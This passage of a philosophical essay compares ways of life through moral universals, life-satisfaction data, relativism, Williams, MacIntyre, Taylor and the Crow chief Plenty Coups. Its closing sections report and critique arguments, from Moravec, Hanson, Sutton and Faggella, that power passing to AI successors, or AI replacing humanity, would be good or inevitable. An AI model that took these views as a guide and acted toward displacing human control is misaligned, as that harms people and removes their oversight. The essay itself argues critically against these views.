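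Despite that near-perfect score, the researchers found evidence of only 4.4 of the seven values per society on average, and they found fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. They suspected gaps in the reports, since societies with more paragraphs showed more of the values. Their coding rules may have made approval easier to find, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval.

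In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each value. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

| Value | Curry and colleagues, by hand, 60 societies | Alfano and colleagues, by software, same 60 | Alfano and colleagues, by software, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
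| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (software also counts generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The software flags too many paragraphs. In one check, it flagged 579 for family values, while the human coders had found 138. It also can't distinguish a paragraph that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. The two studies share an archive and an author, so the larger one adds breadth but little independent confirmation. A 2023 paper on religion and cooperation, *Gods are watching and so what?*, listed problems that affect research on coded ethnographies in general, including missing data and unrepresentative samples.

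Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. The researchers suggested that in such cases two of the seven values conflict. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if every exception can be explained as a conflict between the values it proposes.

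Even if the agreement is real, it may not extend to how societies rank or apply the values. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, but their material did not let them measure this. In a comment published with the article, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Both believed in fairness, but the player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

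People can also come into conflict because they share a value. An official who is loyal to the nation and an elder who is loyal to the valley both approve of loyalty, and that is partly why they disagree about the school. The human coders found respect for property in more societies than any other value, but the researchers noted that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other.

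*Unearthing the Foundations* reports a test of a rival theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers showed pictures of wrongdoing to Hadza hunter-gatherers, Datoga pastoralists and Iraqw farmers and herders. The responses did not consistently fall into the five divisions. Hadza and Datoga participants reacted more strongly than Americans to violations of purity and less strongly to violations of care. People who agree that kindness is good may still differ in how much it matters to them.

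The agreement may also reflect shared biology. Curry and colleagues explained it partly by natural selection, which favoured people who cooperated. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. How much of human morality is inborn is uncertain. Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, reported that an attempted replication had cast doubt on a famous finding that babies prefer those who help others over those who hinder them.

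Whether these values are inborn or learned, they suit creatures who depend on each other, and some of the reasons for them might also apply to machines. A machine that gained from trading with others would have a reason to return favours, but one that could take whatever it wanted might not. Human agreement on these values would not give it a reason.

### Satisfaction with little money

People with very low incomes can report high satisfaction with their lives. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, most of them with estimated incomes below $1,000 a year. Their average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. Global polls tend to miss such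 people, so their results may seem to support an official who judges ways of life by income. In the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, national averages above 7 occurred only in countries with more than $40,000 of output per person.

The interviewers asked how satisfied people were with their lives, a question that tends to produce higher scores than Gallup's ladder. In the latest comparison, the difference averaged about a point. Subtracting a point would still leave four of the 19 communities above 7, though the difference may be larger in poor places. Households with more possessions reported somewhat higher satisfaction, but their village explained much more of the variation.

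So the official can't infer from the villagers' low income that they are dissatisfied. But they might still lack something important, and they might not lose by moving. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed only heads of household, so a girl of fourteen would not have been asked. Not every such study finds high scores, either. *Happy just because*, a 2021 study of three Indigenous societies, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral. When people explained their answers, they mentioned health in all three societies and, to a lesser extent, social life.

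Satisfaction may matter more in some cultures than in others. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, used data from 61 countries to argue that aiming for as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes an earlier survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which about 97% wanted to be at least a little happy but only 15% chose the maximum as their ideal. Over 80% in Germany and Iceland wanted to be more than "very happy", while 70% of those in Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan set their ideal below that level. A score of 7 might therefore disappoint someone in Germany but be about right for someone in Bhutan.

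### Who writes the list

These findings support the wider objection that every list of goods and every survey question reflects its author's culture. Most research on life satisfaction comes from a small part of the world. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, noted that 83% of the 462 studies in a recent meta-analysis came from Western settings and only two from sub-Saharan Africa. They also cited research suggesting that some items in a standard questionnaire translate poorly in Namibia. A 2026 paper on Chinese ideas of happiness, *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, argues that the usual scales may miss the communal and moral sides of well-being.

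Nussbaum replied that people within a culture disagree, and that those who speak for it are often its most powerful members. A widow whose relatives forbid her to work outside the home may reject that rule without having read any Western philosophy. Nussbaum also meant her list to be open to revision, and worded it generally so that each country could work out the details. She distinguished justifying a standard from forcing it on people. Someone can think that a neighbouring country falls short and still believe that persuasion is the only acceptable response.

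Sen questioned whether the values in dispute were Western. In "Human Rights and Asian Values" (1997), he pointed out that the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar had defended tolerance, and that Plato and Augustine were no less authoritarian than Confucius. In a 1999 essay on democracy, he argued that a value is universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, even if not everyone consents to it. But he refused to endorse one fixed list of capabilities, because he thought people should choose and weigh them through public discussion.

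These replies seem to answer the objection in its simplest form. Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true, and people outside Europe have good reason to accept the germ theory of disease. But if authors with similar backgrounds write most of the lists and surveys, they are likely to leave out the same things. The villagers might say that they owe rituals to the spirits of the land, and that duty has no obvious place among Nussbaum's ten capabilities. She could put it under religious freedom, but the villagers see it as a debt, not an opportunity.

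Sen's approach would let them add it. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that if people must give up a traditional way of life to escape poverty or early death, those directly affected should take part in the decision. In the village, that would include the widow and the girl as well as the heads of household. An elder who believes that the young owe him obedience may reply that this procedure already favours the city's way of life.

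## The case that "better" depends on a culture, and how cultures can still be compared

The elder who says that the young owe him obedience might also argue that villagers and city people have different standards, and that nobody can judge from outside both which is right. This is relativism, the view that a judgement of better or worse is true only relative to the standard of some culture or group.

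According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, people also associate the term "moral relativism" with the claims that cultures disagree deeply about morality and that we should tolerate those who disagree with us. Many people hold these views together, but each needs its own defence.

### Disagreement, relativism and tolerance

It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement between societies is about basic values. Wong (1998) pointed out in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may hold the same values but apply them in different conditions. If villagers leave all their land to one son while city people divide their savings equally, both may be trying to keep their children out of poverty, since a field split five ways would leave each share too small to support a family. A relativist can reply that different conditions don't explain every disagreement. It is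 hard to see how they would explain disagreements about eating animals, or about sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred.

Even a very deep disagreement, like the one between Nussbaum's warrior and pacifist, doesn't show that no answer is right. A relativist needs a further reason, such as that nobody can say what would settle a moral dispute.

Even if relativism is true, it does not follow that outsiders should leave the village alone. "It is wrong to interfere with other cultures" is itself a moral judgement. If it is true only relative to some standards, it gives no reason for restraint to a missionary whose own standards require him to convert the valley. If it applies to him anyway, at least one moral rule holds whatever a culture accepts, and relativism is false. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection more than once, and in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*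 (1985) he called it "seriously confused" to draw a universal duty of toleration from relativism.

So being a relativist or a universalist doesn't settle whether someone will interfere. Villagers who want the government to leave them alone would do better to argue that people should run their own affairs, or that coercion does harm.

### The anthropologists' case

The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict did much to make relativism popular. In a 1934 article, "Anthropology and the Abnormal", she told of a chief of the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of Canada, whose sister and niece never came back from a trip to Victoria, perhaps because they drank bad whisky or their boat capsized. The chief asked his warriors whether he or someone else should wail. They set out, found seven men and two children asleep, killed them, and felt good that evening. Among his own people the chief was mourning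 properly, though Benedict's readers might have thought he was ill. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

The story is good evidence that upbringing shapes what people feel about killing, but weaker evidence that the killing was right for anyone. Benedict's definition leaves out the victims' view of the killing unless they belonged to the society whose habits count.

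In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting a declaration of human rights, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* in response. His main target was colonial rule. He argued that Europeans and Americans had told much of the world that its ways of life were inferior, and had used this to justify exploiting people and denying them control of their own affairs. He feared that a declaration written from Western values would continue the practice. He gave three principles: individuals develop through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures; nobody has found a way to rank cultures by quality; and standards are relative to the culture they come from.

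Herskovits was right about much of the history, but his argument for respect has a gap. If nobody can rank cultures, nobody can show that the valley is inferior, but a government could respond to that with indifference as easily as with respect. He also wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". A girl whose society permits bride capture would then count as free when someone seizes her.

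He did leave a way to oppose governments that persecute or conquer. Citizens could appeal to the deeper values of their own culture. In a reply published the following year, the anthropologist Julian Steward suspected this was a loophole for condemning Nazi Germany. The appeal works only where the deeper values are better than the government's, and someone has to judge whether they are.

The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which commits the association to "protest and oppose" when any society denies its own members or others the chance to realise their capacity for culture. The declaration starts from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights but also claims rights for groups. On that basis, anthropologists could object both to a state that suppresses the villagers' language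 and to villagers who force girls into marriage.

The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* goes further and calls human rights inherent in human existence, though it describes earlier attempts to write them down as "culture-bound". It also says that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although people came to treat his text as something like an official position. The association's change of position doesn't refute relativism, but it is significant that anthropologists who had begun working with vulnerable indigenous groups wanted a standard they could use against those groups' oppressors.

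### Agreements and human needs

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a more careful argument in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He thought that when we say a person ought not to have done something, we assume that the person has reasons not to do it, and that we share them. In his view, these reasons come from an implicit agreement among members of a group, who intend to act in certain ways provided that the others do too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he held that a moral demand applies only to someone who accepts it or rejects it only out of ignorance.

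As evidence for these agreements, Harman pointed out that most of us think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to help one. He explained this as the result of a bargain between people of unequal power. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but a strict duty to help would fall mostly on the rich and strong. So the parties settled on a strong rule against harm and a weak one in favour of aid.

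He also imagined intelligent beings from outer space who care nothing for human life. We could call them dreadful enemies and fight them, but he thought it would be odd to say they ought not to attack us. The same would presumably apply to machines that had no reason to care about people.

It may be pointless to tell such beings that they are acting wrongly, but the statement can still be true. Harman's bargain also explains our rules better than it justifies them. If the strong got better terms because they were strong, the widow and the girl may reasonably ask why they should accept the result.

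Harman limited this argument to judgements about what a person ought to do or was wrong to do. Someone who accepts the argument can still say that the outcome of the attack would be terrible. So even if it works, it doesn't show that "better" depends on a culture. Harman also defended wider versions of relativism. *What Is Moral Relativism?* distinguishes the view that different people are subject to different ultimate demands from views about what moral judgements mean and what makes them true.

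David Wong, another American philosopher, thinks that several moralities can be true. *Natural Moralities* (2006) treats morality as something people developed mainly to help them cooperate and to help each of them lead an orderly and worthwhile life. Human needs and tendencies limit which moralities can serve these purposes. For example, people who never get anything back will eventually stop cooperating, so any adequate morality needs some norm of returning good for good. Wong also thinks that a morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods, and a rule that keeps women out of the village council because they supposedly can't reason would not meet that requirement.

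Many different moralities fit within these limits. In the *Analects*, a duke boasts to Confucius that a man in his country was so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own village, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that there is uprightness in this. Wong would allow that a morality based on relationships and one based on individual rights can both be adequate. On this view, the villagers who count kinship double and the city people who count it half may both be right.

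Wong's limits apply regardless of what a culture accepts, so he is a universalist about them and a relativist about the questions they leave open. That makes him closer to Nussbaum than the labels suggest, since she also thought a question could have several good answers. They would probably disagree more about individual freedom, which her list protects in some detail.

### The reformer and the person between two cultures

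If "right" just means what a society approves of, as Benedict thought, then reformers are wrong by definition. Suppose the fourteen-year-old girl tells the village council that bride capture is wrong. Because most of her neighbours approve of it, her claim is false. If she persuades enough of them, her claim will become true, although nothing about bride capture itself will have changed. It is also unclear what she could say to persuade them, since the majority's approval already settles the question.

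Harman and Wong can avoid this result. Harman allowed that people can reason from what they already accept to a more coherent position, so the girl might ask why her neighbours will take a family's daughter by force but would never take its goat that way. Wong could ask whether anyone can justify the practice to the girl. But both replies let her appeal to a standard other than what her community now approves of, which concedes a lot to the universalist.

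Relativism has more trouble with people who belong to two cultures. For example, a health worker who grew up in the valley and trained in the city might learn that some men plan to seize her cousin. Calling the police would betray her family by village standards, but staying silent would make her an accomplice by city standards. A relativist can tell her what each standard requires, but she already knows that and wants to know what to do.

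The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people who live between two communities show what is at stake in relativism. Chopra (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*, quotes him on someone who speaks one language with older relatives and another with the outside world, and whom economic pressure may force to choose between the two communities. The choice may involve much more than language, because using a language can mean taking a view of the world for granted. The blog post *More about MacIntyre* (2006) gives his example of a person in Ireland in 1700 who can live among both the native Irish and the English settlers. This person must call one town Doire Colmcille, after St Columba, when speaking with the Irish, and Londonderry when speaking with the English. Each name implies an account of whose town it is, and there may be no neutral name.

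Psychologists have studied how people manage when they don't fit neatly into one culture. Such people are a difficulty for relativism because it assigns each judgement to a culture.

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams argued that cultures are not sealed, unified wholes, and that their members disagree about what their values are and require. An anthropologist who reports what "the culture" believes may be passing on what a few confident informants believe. Williams agreed that "a fully individuable culture is at best a rare thing", since cultures constantly meet and borrow from each other.

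The village's society might be the valley, the wider Buddhist region or the nation. The school may be an obvious improvement by national standards and a disaster by the valley's. If "better" is relative to a society, whoever draws that society's boundary decides whether the school is an improvement. Williams raised this problem in *Interlude* about black people in the United States. People could disagree about whether to regard black Americans as a society of their own or to see their values and future as bound up with those of a larger group.

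A relativist can reply that judgements are relative to standards, regardless of who holds them or where, which removes the need for boundaries. But then the elder can no longer claim to speak for the village. He and the girl each have their own standard, and being born in the same valley doesn't give his any authority over her.

### Lives that people could and could not adopt

Williams thought that relativists and their opponents both made the mistake of drawing a single line between "us" and everyone else. Other groups are at varying distances from us, and he thought the most important question was whether we could actually come to live as they do.

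A way of life is a real option for a group if they already live it, or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Two outlooks are in real confrontation if there is a group for whom both are real options. If people know of both but can't adopt one of them, the confrontation is notional. For example, nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, because the society that gave that life its meaning is gone.

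Options can also be one-way. Williams observed that members of surviving traditional societies could take up some version of modern life, but modern people could not take up traditional life. An accountant born in the capital could move to the valley, learn to plough and attend the rites, but she would only be acting unless she came to believe in the spirits of the land.

Williams held a view he called the relativism of distance. On this view, words like "good" and "wrong" apply to a whole way of life only in a real confrontation, where people living one way have the other as a real option. In a notional confrontation, where they don't, we make no judgement. The elder can't use this view to shield village life from judgement, because city life is a real option for the villagers. Williams thought that all confrontations between cultures existing today were real.

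The view is harder to accept about the past. The British philosopher Mary Midgley discussed a supposed samurai custom of testing a new sword on a passing stranger. None of us could become samurai, but that doesn't seem to be a reason not to call the custom cruel. Williams accepted that we can apply words for virtues and vices to people in distant societies, though he thought we then tend to lose sight of the practices they lived by. He also suspected that justice might be an exception, because our ideas of justice descend from those of past societies.

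A further problem is that nobody today could seriously believe in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, but we still say that the theory was false. Williams thought ethics was different because he doubted that ethical outlooks answer to facts in the way that chemistry does. But someone who believes in a universal standard has no reason to stop judging a way of life because it is distant. The lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) notes how little Williams changed the argument after 1974 and describes it as "seriously compressed in the wrong place".

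We can apply Williams's distinction to machine societies, though he was not writing about them. After a handover of decisions, people would still live in the new society. If they could do so without deceiving themselves about who was in charge, it would be a real option, and we could call it good or bad. In a gradual transformation, each generation might have a real choice about the next small change, but the lives of its distant descendants would be no more open to it than the samurai's life is to us. After a replacement, no people would be left to live the new life, so the confrontation would be notional unless a person could become one of the machines and survive the change.

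If so, the relativism of distance would rule out calling a civilisation of machines either bad or better, whether we find it repugnant or want it. But we could still judge the decision to bring it about, because that decision would end a way of life that people are living now.

Williams noticed that the future is unusual because we can be in a purely notional confrontation with later people's values and still be partly responsible for them. He advised against trying to "seal determinate values into future society". He thought we should leave later generations resources, knowledge and the practice of free inquiry, and teach more than that only to our immediate successors. This advice is harder to follow with machines. Human descendants will form their own values if we stand back, but anyone who builds a machine that acts for itself has to give it some aims or a way of acquiring them. Williams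 later defended human partiality towards humans, and Nicholas Agar has argued for a relativism of species, but neither argument depends on the idea of distance.

### Showing that a change is a gain

The villagers are in a real confrontation, so they still need a way to compare their life with the city's. They can't rely on eventual agreement alone. Williams imagined Martians who threaten to destroy the planet unless humans converge on one form of ethical life. People might do so within a couple of generations, but their agreement would show only that the threat had worked. If the Martians could then stop the threats without suppressing reflection or supplying a myth, and people went on living that way contentedly, it would be a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps not the only one. The same test applies to forced assimilation. We learn more from grandchildren who know what happened and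 can leave than from those who have read only the government's version.

MacIntyre thought that one tradition could defeat another by the loser's own standards. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977, begins with ordinary people whose understanding of their lives has collapsed. For example, someone believes that his employers and colleagues value him, but they suddenly fire him. He needs a new account of what was going on, and a good one must also explain why he believed the old one and how it misled him. MacIntyre held that traditions of thought can reach the same kind of crisis, and that a rival tradition sometimes provides the remedy. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes changing traditions in such a case as "a movement toward greater intelligibility, not an irrational choice".

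Suppose the villagers perform every rite for ten years and hail destroys the barley in six of those years. By their own standard, something has gone wrong. They may first look for a mistake in the rites or an offence against the spirits. A teacher from the city can explain that the hail comes from warm air rising against the mountain. She can also explain why the rites once seemed to work: hail used to be rare, and people remembered the years when good weather followed the rites. If her forecasts succeed and the ritual specialists can't explain her success, the villagers have a reason to change their minds that doesn't require them to think like city people already.

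But what the villagers have learned about hail settles very little about where to live. They may still value the rites for bringing families together or for expressing gratitude. And if city people admit that their old people are lonely and can't work out why, a villager may be able to explain it, even though the village's tradition was wrong about hail.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed MacIntyre's idea in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989). He complained that people who want to settle moral disputes usually ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that prove one of them right. Deep disputes rarely have such criteria. But we can sometimes show that a particular move from one view to another is a gain, even if we can't score the two views separately, and Taylor described several ways to do this.

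In one, the new view explains difficulties that holders of the old view already recognise. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo and his successors treated continued motion as needing no explanation. This removed the problem and showed why people who looked for the missing mover had never found one.

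In another, the new view succeeds at something that defenders of the old view had thought unimportant but can't dismiss. Pre-modern scholars wanted to understand humanity's place in a meaningful order, and they might have called steam engines irrelevant to that aim. But everyone has some use for practical knowledge, and the old view implied that there would never be much of it. Its enormous growth therefore needed an explanation that the old scholars couldn't give.

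Taylor thought some moral changes were similar. Crowds in eighteenth-century Europe watched executioners torture murderers to death. The crowds knew pain was bad, but they thought a terrible crime had upset a cosmic order that only a terrible punishment could restore. Once people stopped believing in that order, pain was still bad and there was much less to outweigh it.

In his last kind of argument, Taylor looks directly at how a person changed. He described a boy called Pete who screamed at his parents and bullied his younger siblings. Pete felt that he was owed something extra as the eldest, but had never put this into words. When he recognised the belief, he rejected it. Pete can be confident that he has improved because he knows he changed by clearing up a confusion.

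This is the least secure of the three. A child whose teachers punished her for years for speaking her language may also say that she used to be confused. As with the abolition of slavery, the difference must lie in how the change happened, and the person who changed isn't always the best witness to that.

Taylor's method can apply even to people whom liberal arguments would not persuade. He discussed Berber tribesmen who might think that honour requires them to kill a kinswoman. It would be useless to read them John Stuart Mill. But people who learn that honour takes different forms elsewhere may begin to ask what true honour is, and whether theirs fits with what God demands. Taylor granted that some such disputes may have no rational solution, and that people would almost certainly lose some goods by moving towards universal rights. His arguments are also only comparative, so they may show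 that one view is better than another without showing that it is the best.

### Plenty Coups and the end of the buffalo

Plenty Coups was a chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who lived by hunting buffalo. In the late 1920s, near the end of his life, he told his story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. He would not talk about the years after the buffalo had gone and the US government had confined the Crow to a reservation. "After this nothing happened," he said. The philosopher Lear (2006) asked in *Radical Hope* what Plenty Coups could have meant.

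Lear tried taking the words more literally, although Plenty Coups might have been describing his own sadness. The Crow had to defend hunting grounds that shifted as they moved. A warrior won honour by "counting coups", for instance by planting a stick in front of the enemy and refusing to retreat past it. As Taylor explained in a review for The New York Review of Books, war was central to Crow life rather than one career among others. Children took their names from famous exploits, women danced with scalps, people prayed for success in war, and fathers raised their sons to be warriors.

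Nobody could count coups on the reservation, even by defying the ban, because the act no longer made sense. Lear compared two customers who want a buffalo burger. One can't have it because the last buffalo has been killed, and the other because he lives at a time when there are no restaurants and nobody knows what "ordering" means. The Crow were like the second customer. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but without wars between tribes it would not have been an act of courage, or even a failed attempt at one. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

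The Crow could no longer judge a decision by their old standard, winning honour in battle, because that was no longer possible. They had no reason to adopt the standard of the people who had confined them. Plenty Coups found another standard in his own tradition. As a boy he had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as Crow boys did, and had dreamed that the buffalo would vanish and a storm would flatten the forest. One tree survived, the home of the Chickadee, a bird that the Crow admired for listening and learning from others. The elders took the dream to mean that the Crow could survive if they listened and learned as the Chickadee did.

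So he urged his people to ally with the United States against rival tribes, to settle as farmers, and to study. "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again," he said of the white man. He distrusted the government and led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear called his attitude radical hope because it was hope for a good life that nobody in his position could yet describe.

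Lear thought that this took courage, but in a thinner sense than the old one. Courage had meant standing behind a stick, and now it meant facing what was happening and acting well without knowing how things would turn out. A Crow warrior of the old kind might not have recognised this as courage at first, but he could have come to see that holding one's ground in battle had been one form of it. The new idea therefore makes sense of the old one, which is close to what Taylor means by a gain.

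Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader whose people defeated General Custer in 1876, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declined to say who was right. Taylor thought Lear's own account showed that Plenty Coups had the better grip on reality, and pointed out that the Crow kept control of large territories. But an 1851 treaty had recognised a Crow territory more than fifteen times the size of today's reservation. We can't know how the Crow would have done if they had fought, though tribes that fought did not generally do better.

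Farming did not defeat hunting in MacIntyre's sense. The Crow faced a crisis because hunters had killed the buffalo and the government had outlawed the wars, not because their tradition had failed to answer its own questions. We can reasonably say that the path Plenty Coups chose was better than despair, and probably better than a last battle, by a standard the Crow could develop from their existing ones. That does not make life on the reservation better than the life they had lost.

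### Who can make the comparison

These arguments depend on people who can learn both traditions from the inside. MacIntyre compared this to learning a second first language. Someone who knows a tradition only in translation may miss what its members count as a failure, and then can't tell whether a rival has solved it. Taylor admitted that we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and that reason may be powerless when cultures are that far apart. He still thought we should try before giving up.

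The village has such people in the health worker and the young woman who came back to teach, although their years away have changed them. The Crow had Plenty Coups, who lived in both worlds for decades. After the last fluent speakers of a language die, nobody can make the comparison in the same way.

With machine successors, we may lack such people from the start. An editorial in The Point on the Crow and AI warned against treating the end of humanity as one more loss that comes with progress, because it would also end the human intellect, imagination and practical reasoning that shared ethical concepts depend on. An advocate of succession will answer that machines could have these faculties too. Perhaps they could, and a machine trained on human writing might come to understand our way of life quite well. But if no human could learn the machines' way of life from the inside, we would have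 to take their word that it was better than ours, as the villagers would have to take the government's word if their only interpreter worked for it.

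## The case that machine successors would be better

Nobody has lived among machine successors, so their advocates can't yet appeal to the judges Mill wanted, people who know both ways of life. The advocates also mean quite different things by "better".

### Mind children

The idea of machines as our children goes back at least to *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected machines to match human complexity within a century and then surpass it, and he thought we could be proud when they called themselves our descendants. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time, but eventually the machines would leave, as grown children do, and their human parents would "silently fade away".

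Moravec thought some people could join the machines. In one scenario, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a simulation, until the patient's mind runs entirely on a computer. Moravec believed the patient would survive, because he thought a person is a pattern, not the matter that carries it. On this view, some people might survive the end of humanity.

The comparison with a family explains why somemight be glad of a successor that outdid us, but it doesn't show that the successor would deserve that gladness. Parents can be ashamed of their grown children, and few would be pleased if their children's success left no room for the rest of the family.

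In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the American economist Robin Hanson argued that AIs will be our descendants, almost literally, and that fighting them because they seem strange is an evolutionary mistake. He used "genes" for whatever codes for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argued that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, people are giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty because they want AIs to share their world, and those AIs will tend to pass these values on when they help build better AIs.

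Much of the argument depends on that definition. The accountant in the capital has her grandmother's DNA but little of her grandmother's culture. A machine trained on recordings of the valley's songs and stories would have some of the culture and none of the DNA. Most villagers would say the accountant was the descendant. Hanson could answer that their instinct is out of date, but natural selection only explains which instincts people have. Even if selection favours people who spread their cultural genes, we can still ask, as Moore would have, whether spreading them is good.

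### Values that will drift anyway

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) gave another argument that doesn't depend on who counts as a descendant. He assumed that culture can shape people in very different ways, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this speed will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our human descendants will soon have values we would find alien, and some of us may live to meet them. They would be "unaligned" with us, a word people normally use for machines whose aims differ from their makers'.

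This argument favors machine successors only by making the human future look worse. People who fear that machines will abandon human values may be comparing machines with human descendants who keep those values, and Hanson thinks we shouldn't expect our descendants to keep them. He concedes that a sudden takeover by a single AI would be faster than ordinary cultural change and less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

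People disagree about how far human values can drift. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which a critic told Hanson that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little. She suggested that biology limits what humans can value but doesn't limit AIs in the same way. Hanson replied that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do. Evidence on present-day cultures partly supports both of them, since people in most societies approve of helping family but differ in how happy they want to be. But all of those people had human bodies and childhoods, so we can learn little from the range of their values about the range for machines.

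Someone who dislikes both futures could also try to slow the drift. Hanson thought this would be a mistake. He wrote that if people had understood what changes were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them, so if long-term change has been good on the whole, that is partly because they didn't know. But people who call those changes progress are judging them by values the changes helped produce, as the accountant does when she is glad at forty that she went to school.

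### The next step for the universe

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from reward, thinks succession is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people.

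That forecast alone doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Sutton also described the history of the universe as a series of stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Animals and people reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, whereas designers who understand an intelligence can change it in new ways and at new speeds. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February, Sutton (2026) suggested that we can view AI as the universe's inevitable next big step, and that if so we should embrace it with courage and pride.

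But a later stage isn't necessarily better. Many physicists expect the universe to end up cold and dark, and few people would consider that better than a universe with stars. People can also adapt to a change they can't prevent and still not think it is good, as Plenty Coups did.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. If machines come to have interests of their own, this is a serious objection to how their owners might treat them. But it supports sharing the world with them more than leaving it to them, since abolishing slavery did not require slaveholders to die out.

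Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because they ease a tension. People who follow AI closely find it painful to think about both its progress and its risks, and this becomes easier if they can see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This gives advocates a reason to check their motives, but it can't show that they are wrong. Their opponents may also be biased by the wish to survive.

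### A worthy successor

Sutton would welcome the step he thinks is coming. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants people to be choosier about their successors. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

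People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the invitation-only event, and Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article, concluded that the view is not fringe. Such an event can show that some people in AI companies take the idea seriously, but not how many. Faggella told Brad Carson, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

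Faggella thinks a successor should have more "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. It covers all the powers by which living things persist, including strength, memory, reasoning and consciousness. Evolution has greatly expanded these powers since the first cells, and Faggella sees no reason for the expansion to stop with us. Outsiders have had trouble defining the term. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, took it to mean something like "the spark of life".

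If potentia is a collection of powers, anyone who wants to rank successors by it has to decide how much each power counts, as the villagers had to do with kinship and health. A very powerful machine that felt nothing might have more potentia than a gentle, conscious one that broke easily. Faggella's talk of a flame suggests he would reject the powerful machine, but if so, consciousness matters for some reason other than the power it gives. More power to persist doesn't by itself make a life better. The society that confined the Crow was much more powerful than they were, and few people would now accept that as proof that its way of life was better.

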